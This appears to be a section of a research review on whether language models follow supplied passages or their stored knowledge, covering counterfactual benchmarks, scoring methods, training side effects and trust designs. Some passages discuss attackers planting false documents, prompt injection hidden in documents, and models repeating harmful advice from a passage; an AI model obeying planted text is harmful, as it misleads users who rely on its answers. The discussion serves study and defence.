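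Step 4 detects a model that answers with a name from any text it is given. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* builds insufficient contexts for HotpotQA questions by replacing one supporting passage with an irrelevant one, so each question has a sufficient and an insufficient version. Ju and colleagues' dataset stores both passages and both answers for every question, so steps 2 and 3 need no extra work with it.

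### Cannot find the answer, or will not give it

The table shows how three imaginary models might answer. The last two columns are extra controls. In one, the question is about what the passage states, and in the other, an invented name replaces Curie's in both the passage and the question.

| Model | No passage | Original passage | Altered passage | Asked what the altered passage states | Invented person |
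|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the passage | Warsaw | Warsaw | Vilnius | Vilnius | Vilnius |
| Finds the answer but won't give it | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw | Vilnius | Vilnius |
| Can't find the answer | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw | A wrong answer |

The last two models give the same results in the first three conditions. The original passage doesn't separate them, because a model that has memorized that Curie was born in Warsaw can answer correctly without using the passage. Only the extra controls show which model can answer from the passage.

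The original passage is still useful for detecting problems unrelated to conflict. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether a Claude Sonnet model would report what a document claims. It did so faithfully for 66.7% of documents that contradicted its knowledge, but for only 10.3% when it reasoned step by step first. For documents that agreed with its knowledge, the rate also fell, from 99.0% to 42.4%. The gap between the two kinds stayed at about 32 points, so the drop does not indicate a stronger preference for the model's own knowledge. Instead, the model became less likely to accept documents in general as genuine, and often treated them as parodies or thought experiments.

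A tester also has to make sure that the input contains the evidence. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) applies the paired test to database tables and shows the model only some of the rows, but always includes those that contain the evidence.

### Scoring a reply that names both answers

A model might reply, "The passage gives Vilnius, but Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." Ming and colleagues count a reply as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so they would score this one as following the passage. A search for the original answer would score it as recall. Searching for both doesn't help, because "The passage gives Vilnius, not Warsaw" contains the same two names but gives the passage's answer. Replies that name both answers can be common, as they were for Llama-3-8B in Bi and colleagues' test.

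Other shortcuts cause other errors:

- For passages that don't answer the question, Ming and colleagues' more lenient rule accepts any reply containing "not" as a refusal. This raises Phi-3-medium's score from 7.4% to 25.3%, though GPT-4o's rises by only 0.2 points. A wrong answer can easily contain "not", so some of Phi-3-medium's gain may be spurious.
- Jeripity Venkata matches only words of at least six letters. If the answer is Christopher Nolan and the model replies "Nolan", the program misses it.
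- Fouilhé and colleagues search the first ten tokens of the reply, which can cut off an answer that follows a long introduction. As a check, they also compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The results agree closely, but the second method always picks one of the two and so can't register a refusal.

A judge model can tell the two Vilnius replies apart. Lai and Huang use Gemini 3 Flash to sort replies into planted answer, true answer, refusal and other error. No person checked the labels, but GPT-5.1 gave the same label as Gemini to 92.0% of a balanced sample of 200 replies. It agreed on only 40 of the 50 that Gemini had labelled "other error", and labelled 7 of the remaining 10 as true answers and 3 as planted ones. The two models agreed on 99.4% of another set of 6,314 replies, but Gemini had labelled 95% of those as the planted answer, so most were probably easy to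 label.

The simplest precaution is to ask the model for only the answer. A program can then label replies that contain exactly one of the two names, and a judge or a person can read the rest.

### FaithEval

Ming and colleagues' FaithEval is one of the best-known tests of context-faithfulness. It has about 4,900 examples of three kinds, and GPT-4o wrote or edited all the passages.

| Kind of passage | Examples | How GPT-4o made it | Expected reply | Human check |
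|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Removed the evidence from a passage in one of ten existing datasets | "unknown" | Three workers voted, with over 98% agreement |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Altered a passage from the same datasets to support a new answer, then joined it to the original | "conflict" | Three workers voted on every example |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Wrote several paragraphs supporting a wrong answer to a school science question | The wrong answer | A pilot study, then string matching |

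In one unanswerable example, the question is whether more people in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives those figures only for 2015. In an inconsistent example, two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The counterfactual questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that each have one correct answer regardless of the passage. GPT-4o wrote a passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong option and included some distracting paragraphs on the same topic.

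In the best-known result, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When given a passage and told to use only the information in it, GPT-4o chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a subset of the examples.

GPT-4o could probably read the passages, since it also recognized 93.2% of the inconsistent ones. For those, Ming and colleagues also tested the altered passage on its own, and most models did no worse with it than with the original. Command R, for example, answered 88% of questions correctly from the altered passages and 81% from the originals. But most of these questions have no answer that a model could have stored, so the results show that models can read edited text, but not what they do when it conflicts with their stored knowledge.

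The 47.5% is an imperfect measure of reliance on memory. The published scores don't separate wrong answers that chose the true option from other wrong answers, although GPT-4o's closed-book score suggests that it usually chose the true option. Some passages don't contain the answer phrase, but on the ones that do, most models still did far worse than without a passage. Some labels are debatable. One passage describes experiments in which wood was slightly magnetic, and ends by saying that magnetism "adds an extra layer of intrigue" to why a branch floats. The label is that the branch floats because wood is magnetic, which the passage suggests but doesn't quite state. The human score implies that such cases are rare, if the subset was typical.

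A model's score also depends on the test set-up. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists Ming and colleagues' score for Llama-3-8B as 66.5%. Si and colleagues, who asked for answers of only a few words, measured 52.0% for the same model without further training.

All of these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. Newer evaluations don't always include the counterfactual part. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models from several companies but uses only FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent examples. The closest recent evidence is Jeripity Venkata's test, which used a similar instruction to use only the document. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open-weight models all gave the false answer 100% of the time. However, his documents were single sentences about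 people and creative works, which are much easier to follow than several paragraphs of invented science. The 66.7% in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* is also a reason not to assume that newer models report every kind of false document.

### What the question asks for

If a passage has been changed to say that Marie Curie was born in Vilnius, a model that still answers "Warsaw", her real birthplace, may have understood the passage and concluded that it was wrong. Unless the prompt makes clear that the answer should come from the passage, this reply doesn't show a failure to read. FaithEval's prompt did make this clear, so GPT-4o's low score shows at least a failure to follow an instruction. Many other tests give only a passage and a question, without this instruction.

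Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, measured how much the wording matters. They used string substitution on Natural Questions passages and kept only the questions that each model could answer without a passage. They then compared five prompts:

- *Basic* gives the passage and the question.
- *Attributed* adds "based on the given text" to the question.
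- *Instruction* begins with an instruction to read the text, which a language model wrote.
- *Opinion* is the "Bob" prompt, which asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".
- *Opinion and instruction* combines the last two.

They also tried adding up to 16 solved examples with either original or altered passages. The table gives GPT-3.5's memorization ratio.

| Prompt | No examples | Original examples | Counterfactual examples |
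|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Attributed | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Five extra words more than halved the ratio, so the ratio under the basic prompt depended in large part on how GPT-3.5 interpreted the question. Llama-2-7B's ratio similarly fell from 44.6% to 15.1% when the prompt combined the opinion wording with an instruction. The added wording did little harm when the passage was true. GPT-3.5's replies contained the right answer 92.1% of the time with the basic prompt and 90.5% with the combined one.

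Original examples made GPT-3.5 rely on memory more, perhaps because it could have answered them without reading the passage. Counterfactual examples had the largest effect, but they also show the model what the test looks like. A low ratio after 16 such examples shows that the model can follow the passage, but it is weaker evidence of what the model does in ordinary use.

A model's answer to a question about a flawed edit can depend on the prompt's wording. An edited passage about the 2017 Super Bowl names "Bosco" instead of Lady Gaga but still mentions the singer's latest album, *Joanne*, which is Lady Gaga's. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the basic prompt and "Bosco" when asked for Bob's opinion. The leftover clue was in the passage both times, so it can't explain why the answer changed.

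Jeripity Venkata repeated this kind of comparison with newer models. He gave each model the same 100 false sentences under two instructions. One was to use only the document, and the other was to use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Only the document | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
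| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

For the first three models, the instruction almost completely determined the answer. The other two often gave the false answer even when told to use their own knowledge, but they may not have known the correct one. On the full set of 450 questions, DeepSeek V3 answered only 39.6% correctly without a document and GPT-5.5 answered 62.0%. Missing knowledge can't explain all of DeepSeek V3's false answers, since it still gave them for 39.4% of the most popular subjects, compared with 3.0% for GPT-5.5.

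This study also shows how implausible substitutes can distort a test. Each substitute came from the same kind of Wikidata entry as the true answer, but the draw was random. One sentence made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another had John Farrow, who died decades before the series began, direct *Breaking Bad*. Llama 4 Maverick resisted 60 false sentences shown without an earlier answer, and a minority of them were absurd in this way. After leaving out all 60, Jeripity Venkata still found that Llama was more resistant on popular subjects once it had committed to an answer, though the effect was weaker. GPT-5.5 showed the same tendency in that set-up, adopting 94.6% of false answers about the least popular subjects and 71.0% about the most popular. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts, but its table shows the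 reverse.)

### Telling the model to check the passage

Because facts go out of date and models have learned different facts, Lai and Huang's FutureBench (November 2026) uses questions linked to dated events, repeats the closed-book probe for every model, and can add new events later. The probe is necessary even with dated events, because a question linked to a recent event can ask about an older fact. For example, one question linked to April 2026 asks which office a politician held from 2018 to 2022.

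The benchmark has 3,629 questions, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacks the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all three in the same news style and at similar lengths, which makes it harder for a model to recognize the false passage by its style.

The next table shows how often each model adopted the false answer under three prompts. It covers only events from before the models' training cut-offs and questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. The middle column is the first column plus the changes that Lai and Huang report.

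| Model | Use both sources and give the answer you believe | Check the passage, then rely mainly on it | Trust your own knowledge, as the passage may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |

The prompt with an instruction to check made every model adopt more falsehoods and refuse more often when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

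This prompt both asks for a check and gives the passage priority. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions using 902 questions about events after the cut-offs. Giving the passage priority without a check raised o4-mini's rate of adopting false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, and the rate with both instructions was 95.6%. The other four models also adopted more false answers when the passage had priority, and fewer when the prompt added a check. The priority rule therefore seems to cause the increase, although the prompts also differ in other wording.

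Because each model answers the same questions under both prompts, a tester can count the individual changes. If b questions move to the false answer, c move away from it, and N is the total, then

change in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) / N

For o4-mini on all the earlier events, b was 976, c was 6 and N was 1,825, which gives a change of 53.2 points. A change this one-sided is very unlikely to be chance. If b were 500 and c were 480, the result would be only about 1 point, even though more than half the answers had changed.

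### Reading without help from memory

*MemoReason*, from September 2026, comes closest to the invented-person control. It takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, writes 12 questions for each, and makes ten versions in which invented names and numbers replace the real ones. The questions are changed to match, so their structure and difficulty should stay the same. Wu and colleagues' earlier benchmark used different questions for its real and altered passages, and *MemoReason* argues that this difference in questions could explain the whole gap in the benchmark's scores.

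It also handles facts that depend on each other, by giving each document rules that the replacements must obey. If a passage gives 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Dates have to stay in order, and lifespans have to be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and 15 people corrected them, which took about 200 hours. Almost half of the questions and answers needed changes.

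All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. More reasoning didn't remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest. If a model that answers 92% of questions about unfamiliar documents correctly often keeps its stored answer on simpler passages, it is unlikely to be because it can't read them. However, a small part of any drop on altered passages may come from unfamiliar content.

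Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions in the invented versions matched the answer from the real version. *MemoReason* concludes that direct recall is not the main cause of errors. This result doesn't carry over to counterfactual examples, which keep the question unchanged, because a question about an invented person gives the model little reason to recall a fact about the real one. A model that always answered "Warsaw" when asked about Curie could still have a rate near zero on the invented versions.

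### Model size

FaithEval attracted attention partly because some large models did worse than small ones. These are the scores on its counterfactual passages for model families with two sizes.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 75.7% (3.8 billion parameters) | 60.8% (14 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5% (8 billion) | 55.2% (70 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 55.7% (9 billion) | 55.7% (27 billion) |
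| Command R | 69.3% (35 billion) | 73.6% (104 billion) |

Two model families got worse with size, one stayed the same and one improved. The larger models also tended to answer more of the questions correctly without a passage, so the passage more often conflicted with the answer they would have given on their own.

Zhou and colleagues tested four InstructGPT models and found that the memorization ratio on all questions rose with model size. When they kept only the questions each model could answer correctly without the passage, the ratio generally fell with size. Larger models had memorized more answers, but were generally less likely to repeat any particular one when the passage contradicted it. However, the filter left 121 questions for the smallest model and 2,773 for the largest, so the models weren't answering the same questions.

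Fouilhé and colleagues' *Memory vs. Context?*, from September 2026, also accounts for facts a model doesn't know. The largest of its six sets of facts pairs countries with other countries' capitals and has 47,299 prompts. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. But recall when the prompt had no false sentence also rose with size, from 13% to 53% across the Pythia models and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base models. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result for unfiltered questions.

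Post-training can affect how often a model gives memorized answers as much as model size does. On average, it lowered the rate of memorized answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral 3, the rate was 20.9 points higher in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models, on average, and 5.0 points lower in the reasoning models.

A fair comparison of model sizes would use models from one family with the same later training, and only questions that all of them can answer from memory. Li and colleagues used only such questions in their 2022 experiments. After the same noisy fine-tuning, PaLM 62B followed altered passages less than half as often as the smaller T5 XXL, the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' filtered result. But PaLM and T5 differ in design as well as size, so the effect of size on these questions is still uncertain.

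## Side effects, and when a model should not follow the passage

Counterfactual training rewards a model for giving false answers. The model might store those answers as facts or lose true ones, and it might become easier to mislead.

### Does the model memorize the false answers?

The models memorized very few of the false answers during KAFT fine-tuning. Li and colleagues checked this by asking each fine-tuned model the TriviaQA training questions again without a passage and counting how often its answer matched the substituted answer. For T5 XL, the rate rose from 6.1% before fine-tuning to 7.2% afterwards, the largest change among the five models. It rose from 0.6% to 0.7% for PaLM 540B and fell from 1.4% to 1.3% for PaLM 62B.

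Having the answer in the passage probably makes a model less likely to memorize it as a fact. Once a model can copy "Vilnius" from the passage, storing Vilnius as Marie Curie's birthplace would hardly reduce its training error. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a comparable effect with instructions. If a training prompt explicitly asks for an unwanted trait, the model can attribute the bad examples to the prompt, and it shows less of the trait when later prompts don't ask for it. This is only an analogy, because a passage isn't an instruction.

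KAFT's result may not hold for every training mix. Its data included questions without a passage, labelled with the model's own earlier answer, which directly discourages memorizing the substitute. Longpre and colleagues' mix had no such examples. KAFT's check also misses some damage because it counts only substitutes. A model that answered "Warsaw" before training and "Paris" afterwards would pass, even though it had lost a fact. Repeating the closed-book probe after training and counting original, substitute and other answers separately would reveal such losses.

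Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers that no passage supports can teach it to answer other questions wrongly too. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write contradictory responses to 11,265 instructions, then fine-tuned 12 chat models of up to 4 billion parameters on mixes in which 25% to 100% of the responses were wrong. The models averaged 81% accuracy on 2,018 test questions before this training, but only about 25% after training on the more contaminated mixes. Because the test questions were new, the models can't simply have memorized false answers to them and must have learned a habit of answering wrongly. Larger models generally learned this habit more readily.

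A counterfactual example's passage may not support its label, for example because a program cut the passage to fit the model's input limit and removed the sentence with the substitute answer. It's therefore worth repeating the string search for the substitute answer on the training inputs after any shortening.

### Does it damage what the model already knows?

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder tested whether models can combine a new premise with stored facts. For example, they asked whether excessive rain would promote cactus growth if it caused deserts to expand. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 such examples with written reasoning raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90% when the premise added something new. When the premise contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy started near the 50% expected from guessing and improved only slightly.

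They then trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts, so that no earlier safety or factuality training could affect the results. Each question combined two facts. A third of the fine-tuning examples had a premise that changed the first fact, a third had one that changed the second, and a third had an irrelevant premise, such as New York being in Canada when the question asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

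The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise named. This gives the right answer when the premise changes the second fact, but when the premise is irrelevant it gives wrong answers, such as "Canada" for the Eiffel Tower, and accuracy on these questions stayed low throughout. Fine-tuning the same models to write out their steps, with no false premise, reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure. Mixing the counterfactual examples into the original training worked much better, and accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds.

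Yamin and colleagues describe the failure as a loss of stored knowledge, but their evidence comes from questions with an irrelevant premise. A model that answers "Canada" might still answer "France" without the premise, and they report no closed-book test to check this. The experiment does show that a model can learn to use new information without learning when it applies. The premises were openly stated as suppositions, unlike passages that present a falsehood as fact.

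Training a model to read passages can also affect its other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter responses explain part of the drop. It was 36.8% on a random sample of 1,000 instructions, but 22.0% among responses whose length stayed similar after training. The training data wasn't counterfactual, so the likely cause is the narrow range of reading tasks. The reinforcement learning in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* did less harm, and for one of its trained models, none of seven general capability scores moved by more than 2.6 points. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data seems a sensible precaution with supervised fine-tuning.

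### Does it make the model easier to mislead?

If the prompt gives only a passage and a question, a model that follows a researcher's edited passage will also follow one planted by an attacker, because the two can be identical word for word. Bi and colleagues' preference training made models give the substitute answer more often, which made them more faithful to the passage and easier to deceive by the same amount. It remains uncertain whether such training also weakens a model when the prompt asks for the truth.

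Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 questions that called for its own knowledge and told it to ignore the accompanying passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, a fall that Jeripity Venkata cites. The 89.2% is not a closed-book score, and the agreeing passages may have raised it. The contradicting passages were real texts supporting another documented answer, so they weren't necessarily false. The result shows that GPT-5.2 is vulnerable to plausible passages even when told to ignore them, but the experiment involved no counterfactual training and so doesn't show that such training caused the vulnerability.

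*When Context Misleads* comes closer to a direct test. Its benchmark has 3,500 questions, each preceded by a false rule and worked examples that follow it. In one, the user presents a personal theory that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. The prompt then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false rule gives 24.

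The experiment compares three kinds of fine-tuning. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks, each presented through a few worked examples. Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn the task from the examples. This resembles counterfactual training, which also makes stored knowledge useless for predicting the label. J-ICL mixes examples where the rule applies with examples where the prompt describes the rule as private, hypothetical or not in use, and the label does not follow it. The table gives correct answers as a share of all answers that matched either reality or the false rule.

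| | Before fine-tuning | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7% | 22.9% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 24.3% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.1% | 22.3% | 8.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 4.3% | 20.3% | 43.3% |

Training models to follow their input made them easier to mislead in every case, though by widely varying amounts. The largest drop, counting all answers, was 14.95 points, for Qwen3-8B after Symbol Tuning. J-ICL avoided most of this harm and gave the best scores on a standard test of learning from valid examples. Removing the examples with inapplicable rules from J-ICL's training lowered Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers to 17.3%, well below its level before training.

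These numbers don't transfer directly to counterfactual question answering, because false rules with worked examples differ from false passages. They do suggest that the mix matters more than the presence of unusual labels. J-ICL also depends on cues such as "a theory I developed", which a careful liar would leave out.

### Does it carry over to other kinds of conflict?

A model trained on swapped names may not learn to follow passages that contradict it in other ways. Shaier and colleagues note in their survey that augmented training data doesn't easily generalize to other methods of creating conflicts. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* cites Joshi and He (2021), who similarly found that training on a narrow range of edits can make a model worse at handling other kinds.

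Results with Context-DPO fit this pattern. In Si and colleagues' tests, Context-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's score on altered Natural Questions passages but lowered its score on FaithEval's invented science. Gupta and Gupta's DPO model improved about four times as much on passages like those it was trained on as on single false sentences. Test format may explain some of these differences, since FaithEval is multiple choice.

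Answer substitution doesn't cover negation, which Shaier and colleagues list as the second most common way to make a conflict, after entity swaps. If a passage states that Curie was not born in Warsaw and names no other place, there is no substitute answer to copy, and a faithful model has to reply that the passage doesn't give her birthplace. A builder could keep negated statements, changed dates and reordered events out of training and use them to test transfer.

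### The case for letting the passage win

Li and colleagues want a relevant passage to override what the model has stored, because retraining a large model whenever a fact changes is too expensive. Editing its weights directly can disturb unrelated knowledge. A developer could instead keep a list of corrections in plain language and supply the relevant ones with each question, but this only works if the model follows them. Shaier and colleagues give the example of medicine, where new treatments keep appearing, so following a new document may matter more than having memorized the old ones.

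A second argument concerns tasks where the user wants to know what a document claims, whether or not it is true. A historian summarizing a propaganda leaflet, for example, needs to know its claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* reports that alignment training can make models silently override such content. Removing the safety examples from training made models more faithful to documents overall, with most of the gain on safety-related material, but also substantially less aligned. Some of the models' resistance to false documents therefore comes from training that developers have good reasons to keep.

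### The case for weighing the passage

The opposing view is that a model that would answer correctly on its own shouldn't switch to a wrong answer because of a bad document. One of Sun and colleagues' deliberately implausible passages recommends sandpaper and motor oil for a toothache. When they asked a model whether someone could treat a toothache at home, it repeated both remedies. The model followed the passage as instructed, but its answer could hurt someone who acted on it.

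Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the alternative situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether the passage is true or false. Their score is the average of two accuracies:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2

They train Llama-3-8B with a form of DPO that compares two lines of reasoning. When the model's own answer is wrong and the passage is true, the preferred reasoning explains why the passage is right, and the rejected reasoning supports the model's answer. When the model's answer is right and the passage is false, the preferred reasoning supports the model's answer. The table compares the trained model with the original model, given an ordinary prompt to use the passage.

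| | No passage | True passage: original → trained | False passage: original → trained | Break-even share of false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA (mistakes from real posts) | 76.7% | 89.8% → 87.5% | 9.7% → 71.6% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0% → 85.3% | 12.0% → 61.0% | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3% → 89.3% | 14.3% → 42.7% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 87.3% → 76.3% | 12.0% → 36.0% | 31% |
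| ClashEval (several subject areas) | 19.3% | 88.0% → 86.3% | 10.7% → 13.3% | 40% |
| FreshQA (includes changing facts) | 32.7% | 91.3% → 70.0% | 2.7% → 29.3% | 44% |

With false passages, the trained model recovered most of the answers it could give without a passage, and nearly all of them on PopQA. But it also rejected some true passages. Averaging the two accuracies treats true and false passages as equally common, which few document collections would resemble. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of false passages at which the gains and losses cancel out:

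break-even share = loss on true passages / (loss on true passages + gain on false passages)

On TriviaQA, the original model gives more correct answers overall if fewer than 18% of the passages are false (10.7 / (10.7 + 49.0)). The comparison isn't entirely fair to the original model, because its prompt didn't warn that the passage might be wrong. An untrained version that also reasoned about both answers had an average score of 53.5%, and training raised this to 62.4%.

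### How each side can reply

Those who favour following the passage can point to the last row, where the trained model lost 21 points on FreshQA with true passages. FreshQA includes the changing facts that documents are supposed to update. An outdated memory and a false passage produce the same kind of conflict, and the model's confidence may be the same in both cases. They could also argue that whoever runs the system is better placed to remove bad documents than the model is to detect them.

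Those who think a model should sometimes reject the passage can argue that nobody checks the whole web. Sun and colleagues warn that models which blindly follow their input may also be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. RedditQA also supports this view, because its false passages are mistakes that people actually made, and resisting them lowered scores on true passages by only 2.3 points.

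Much of the disagreement about when a model should follow the passage comes from people having different applications in mind. If a company's system answers questions from its own current handbook, few passages are false and many of the facts are not stored in any model, so the model should nearly always follow the passage. A search assistant that reads anonymous posts faces the opposite conditions. The hard case is a system that receives both kinds of document with nothing to distinguish them.

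### Designs between the two

One compromise is for the model to report the conflict. In *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) train a model to use the passage when it can't answer from memory, to ignore an unhelpful passage, and to give both answers when the passage contradicts its memory. In one example, the passage says Sacramento is the capital of Harding County. The target response describes the passage as contradictory, then gives California from memory and Harding County from the passage. Users can then take the passage's answer if they want updated facts, or the answer from memory if they are worried about misinformation.

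Their method leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to the model's internal activations:

new activations = old activations + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1, trained to be near 1 when a passage is contradictory or unhelpful and near 0 otherwise. The added part is 0.0004% of the model's size, and 200 questions were enough to train it. Zeng and colleagues report better results with misleading and unhelpful passages and no loss with helpful ones.

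The weak point is the definition of knowledge. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly in all three attempts, and as unknown if it fails all three. A question with a firmly stored but outdated answer is therefore "unknown", and the training target is to follow the passage without mentioning a conflict. In use, the model has no answer key for identifying which of its firmly stored answers are outdated. It may report conflicts with accurate documents, and users who see many false alarms may stop reading them.

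The two-answer format of Neeman and colleagues avoids this decision by always giving both answers, although the memory answer isn't fully independent of the passage. Explicit instructions let the developer decide, but they work well with only some models. The trained prompt marker from *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* also lets the developer decide.

Li and colleagues suggest extending their order of priority to several sources:

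trusted passage > the model's stored knowledge > less trusted passage > irrelevant passage

They didn't test this, but counterfactual examples would suit it well, because the same altered passage can have different labels. For a passage that gives Vilnius as Curie's birthplace, the training examples might look like this:

| Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|
| "According to the passage, where was Marie Curie born?" | Vilnius |
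| The application marks the source as trusted | Vilnius |
| The application marks the source as unverified | Warsaw, with a note that the passage gives Vilnius |
| No indication of how reliable the source is | The developer's default, such as both answers |

True passages also need to appear under every one of these prompts. If every passage marked unverified in the training data were false, the model could learn to reject anything with that mark. The application should also put the mark outside the passage, where the writer of a planted document can't change it.
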